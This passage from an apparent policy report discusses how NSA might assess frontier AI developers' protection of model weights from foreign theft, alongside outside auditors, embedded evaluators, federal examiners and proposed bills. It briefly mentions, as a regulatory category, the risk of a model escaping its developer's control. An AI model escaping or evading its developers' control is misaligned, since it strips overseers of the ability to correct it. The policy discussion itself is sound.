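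Still, NSA's knowledge of attackers is a reason to involve it, but not to make it the only judge. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues against leaving model reviews to intelligence officials influenced by the AI industry, because such reviews would not be independent. In a security assessment, NSA could describe the attacker and help plan the red teaming, while another body examined the evidence and signed the finding. That body could be one of the federally funded research centers in Liu's proposal. The center would still depend on NSA's account of the attacker, but it would have no use for the developer's models in spying and no reason to want a flaw left unfixed.

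### Auditors, embedded evaluators and federal examiners

Other outsiders are about to get more access to developers, and some of their work could overlap with an NSA assessment.

Six companies promised under the September White House accord to hire outside auditors, who are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Those controls concern model safety rather than theft of the weights by foreign states, and NSA has no role in them. A company could ask its auditor to cover theft too, but nobody would require it to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signers did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method, so two companies' auditors could check quite different things. Desai (2026),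 in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a loophole in the accord, asks who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. A month later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

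OpenAI announced its version on 16 November. Staff from four AI safety and research organizations will work as "embedded assessors." Altman had promised "employee-like access," but researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

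These limits would be a bigger problem for a security assessment than for many tests of a model. An engineer who knows about the backup server may mention it only if an examiner happens to ask, and an approved list might leave that engineer out. Employees may also be nervous about talking to examiners. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If NSA interviewed a developer's staff, the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering.

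The four assessors, which do not include NSA, will mostly look at AI safety, including ways to stop models from behaving badly. It is unclear whether any of them will examine protection against foreign states. Anthropic's plans also leave this unclear. Amodei's 30 November outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators for all leading developers, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

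**Federal examiners.** *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, comes much closer to a security assessment. It proposes that a team of federal examiners work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft and misuse.

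The examiners would therefore cover theft, though the proposal does not mention NSA or specifically mention state attackers. But it would have the intelligence and defense agencies help write a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level, and NSA belongs to both groups. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. If NSA took part, it could help most by specifying which attacker the safeguards at each level must stop. Otherwise an examiner could approve defenses that would stop a criminal but not a foreign intelligence service.

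### Four ways to give a finding effect

After all this, the developer may still leave the backup server as it is. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they work less well when enforcement is weak. They describe four models for frontier AI, which correspond roughly to voluntary repair, contract terms, certification and law. The roles for NSA in the table are suggestions.

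| RAND's model | What happens if the developer ignores a finding | What NSA could do | Security RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing, apart from market pressure | Share intelligence and run red teams on request | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Agencies can suspend or withdraw approval to use its models | Describe the attacker for the highest tier and test the developers in it | Medium |
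| Industry-led certification | The industry body can withdraw the certificate and publish the reason | Advise on the standard and approve red teams | Medium-low |
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator can impose penalties or suspend operations | Run penetration tests for the regulator | High |

Voluntary repair is closest to the present arrangement. It works well for easy fixes, and a developer would probably close the backup server within a day. It is less effective when a repair would disrupt the developer's work. If NSA recommended cutting the number of researchers who can read the weights from 300 to 20, the developer might refuse because of the delay to its research, particularly if its competitors had not made the same change.

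Contract terms have more force, but only over developers that want the government's business. Mitch and colleagues would base this approach on FedRAMP, with private assessors, regular scans and tougher requirements for more sensitive uses. They warn that very strict rules could drive developers away. The AI security framework that Congress ordered the Pentagon to write for its contractors could have the same problem. NSA's findings would matter most if a contract made approval for the most sensitive uses depend on them, because an agency could then stop using a model until the developer fixed the flaws NSA had found.

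Certification would let the industry run its own system. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with some of these features. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that developers would pay for it, with government backing and a board mostly of independent experts. But it would test models for dangerous abilities, not examine how developers protect the models, so a security certificate would need a separate program. NSA already oversees the evaluation of commercial products for national security systems, so approving the teams that test developers would be fairly familiar work. Mitch and colleagues think that developers would be more likely to take rules seriously if they helped write them, but that the rules might be weaker as a result.

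Law is the only one of the four that would apply to a developer that wants neither a certificate nor a government contract. It would also cost industry the most. Mitch and colleagues propose a new institute in the Commerce Department, with goals for stopping state attackers and the power to inspect every developer of high-risk models. The institute could borrow NSA's red team but make the decision itself, which would keep an intelligence agency from acting as a regulator.

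A bipartisan bill from November would give NSA a more direct role. Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, developers would have to give NSA access to covered models before release and generally follow its recommendations before deploying them. NSA would have 30 days for each review, extendable by another 30, and developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would not examine how well the developer protects the model, even though 60 days would be enough for a first look at who can copy the weights.

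Anthropic's draft bill would instead have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only that department could ask a court to halt a model, and the bill would bar other agencies, presumably including NSA, from suspending one. The qualifying risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. The last of these seems intended for a model that escapes on its own, though theft by a foreign state would also put a model beyond its developer's control.

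OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also says that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. That principle is broad, and a developer could satisfy a weak version of it without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

None of these federal proposals is law. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, so a state may require regular audits before Congress does. Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could bar developers from training more powerful models until they fix weaknesses that let China steal their weights. He thinks both parties might support this. Under such a law, someone would have to decide whether the fixes had worked, and NSA would be a natural adviser.

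Passing it would be hard. Senate Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. The current bills also lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs.
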